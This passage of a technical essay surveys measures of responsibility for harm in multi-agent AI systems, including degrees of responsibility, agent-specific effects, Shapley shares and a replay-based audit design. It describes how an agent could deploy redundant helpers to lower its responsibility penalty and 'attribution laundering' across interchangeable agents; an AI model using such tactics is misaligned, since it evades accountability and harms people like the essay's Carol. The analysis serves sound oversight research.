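The simplest fix is to assess the two deployments as one joint action, which has a harm of 1 on both accounts when compared with deploying neither helper. This is clearly right when one agent deploys both helpers. It is also natural when two copies of the same agent follow the same policy, since a designer can change what both do.

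When agents are independent, someone has to decide which acts to group together and how to divide the harm between the agents. Counting the full harm against both agents would remove the incentive for each to use the other's act as an excuse. But an agent that can't influence the other would then have to turn down useful work even when refusing wouldn't reduce the harm to Carol.

### Degrees of responsibility

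Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's own act would make a difference. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, each supporter's vote already makes a difference, so each supporter has a degree of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five others must switch before one more vote matters, so the degree is 1/6. In Carol's case, one other deployment has to change, so each agent has a degree of ½.

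These degrees aren't shares of the outcome, since they add up to 6 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that they don't behave like probabilities.

An agent that hasn't yet acted can use a related measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility it expects to have given what it knows. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

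For the agents with helpers, the expected degree is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × ½, which never falls below ½. At λ = 100 and *p* = 0.99, an agent that multiplies its harm penalty by this degree needs a fee above 50.5 to deploy its helper, compared with a fee above 1 if it uses total harm.

The penalty still shrinks as more agents take part. With 100 helpers, each sufficient, every deployment has a degree of 1/100, so an agent with λ = 100 needs a fee only slightly above 1. An agent could also add spare helpers itself, since deploying ten where one would do lowers the degree of each deployment from 1 to 1/10.

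*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) addresses this kind of manipulation with measures under which an agent can't lower its responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change. These measures protect against spare helpers only if they count the helpers' actions as the agent's own.

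They also change the definition of causation, because the Halpern-Pearl definition can give odd results when agents respond to one another, as it did for the officer and the spy. In their example, an assassin poisons someone's coffee only if a bodyguard has already added an antidote. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it. Their definition takes into account what each agent knew when it acted. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

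These measures require a causal model of all the agents and a search for causes that grows quickly with the number of decisions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) speeds up the search with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the more promising combinations first.

### Measuring an effect through other agents

A different line of work asks how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, calculate this by considering three versions of events:

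1. The agent takes an alternative action, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The agent takes its actual action, and everything happens as it did.
3. The agent takes its actual action, but selected other agents do what they would have done in the first version, while the rest do what they actually did.

The effect through the selected agents is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second. With one agent and one helper, the alternative is not to deploy the helper. In the third version the agent still deploys the helper, but the helper does nothing, as it would have if it had not been deployed. Carol keeps her savings, so the harm through the helper is 1. A measure of direct harm leaves this harm out. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using their method to define the harm that an action causes through a set of agents, but they don't develop the idea.

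The main test simulated sepsis treatment, with an AI that recommends treatments and a clinician who can override it. The analysis covered failed treatments and alternative actions that would very probably have led to success. Even when the clinician placed considerable trust in the AI, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 also had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician. So an AI's recommendation can look much worse than the alternative mainly because of how the clinician would have reacted.

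In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) split the total effect of an action into a part that runs through agents' later decisions and a part that runs through changes in the environment. For one simulated patient, overriding the AI at the tenth step would have given an 82% chance of success. Of the override's total effect, 45.6% ran through what the clinician and the AI would have done next, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

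They then divide the agents' part among the individual agents with the Shapley value. This method from game theory adds the agents one at a time, records how much each addition changes the result, and averages over every possible order. When a rival would have stepped in, the total effect of not deploying is 0, but the agent's own helper gets +½ and the rival's helper gets −½. The separate values show that the agent's helper did damage and that deploying it kept another source of damage away, which the total alone does not show.

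When both helpers act, however, every part of the effect is 0, so the method has nothing to divide. If the first agent hadn't deployed, the second helper would have behaved exactly as it did, and Carol would still have lost her savings.

The method also assumes that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a higher value of the random factor never moves the result down the order. Any observed behaviour fits some model of this kind, so data can't refute the assumption. In another simulation with a known correct order, assuming a wrong one could distort the estimates considerably. An agent's choice among three tools probably has no natural order, though a patient's symptoms may.

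### Replaying the record with agents removed

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, address redundant helpers directly. They describe "attribution laundering", in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single agent makes a difference. They propose recording everything a multi-agent system does and, after an incident, replaying the record with some agents removed.

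Let v(S) be the probability that removing the agents in group *S* would have prevented the harm. The *synergy residual* compares removing everyone at once with removing each agent separately:

ρ = [v(everyone) − Σ v(each agent alone)] / v(everyone)

A value near 1 means that removing the whole group would have prevented the harm, but removing any one agent would not have. A value of zero or below means that the harm prevented by removing each agent separately adds up to at least as much as the harm prevented by removing the whole group. The investigators can also hold recorded events fixed during a replay, as the Halpern-Pearl definition allows. Sardianos and colleagues call the result a contingent effect. The investigators also use the Shapley value to divide the harm among the agents.

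Three small cases with two helpers show what each measure picks up.

| | Both act, either is enough | First acts, second would have stepped in | Both act, both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by removing the first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm prevented by removing the second | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm prevented by removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy residual | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley shares | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
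| Largest contingent effects | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The residual reveals redundancy in the first two cases, where removing one helper at a time makes no difference. But it doesn't distinguish between those cases, and the Shapley value assigns half of the harm to a helper that never did anything. The contingent effects correctly identify the helper that acted in the middle case, but when both helpers act, these effects are zero for each, for the same reason that the actual-cause account fails there. An investigator therefore needs the measures together. Sardianos and colleagues report them side by side, and they reject the 1/(1 + *k*) formula because *k* counts changes away from actual values, which the modified Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't allow. Counting the members of the smallest joint cause would avoid this problem. The pair of deployments then gives ½ each, and the six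 votes needed to overturn an 11–0 result give 1/6.

Replay replaces the hand-written causal model with a record, which must include the random seeds, the exact model versions and every response from an outside tool. The agents mustn't be able to tamper with it. If a company uses models that a provider updates without notice, the replayed agents may not behave like the originals, and Sardianos and colleagues would then withhold any claim about causes. *HANSARD* also describes a design that nobody has yet built, and it doesn't test the residual on known cases. Many systems keep spare agents in case one fails, and these would look like laundering too.

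Removing an agent from the replay also means choosing a baseline in which the agent did nothing. An agent that could have stopped a harmful helper but didn't will therefore look innocent, because removing that agent doesn't change the outcome.

Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments, and they want their system to supply evidence rather than verdicts on responsibility. That suits an investigation after the fact, but an agent deciding whether to deploy a helper has no record of events to replay. It would have to simulate the other agents beforehand or use a rule such as the expected degree of responsibility, which requires only an estimate of what the others will do.
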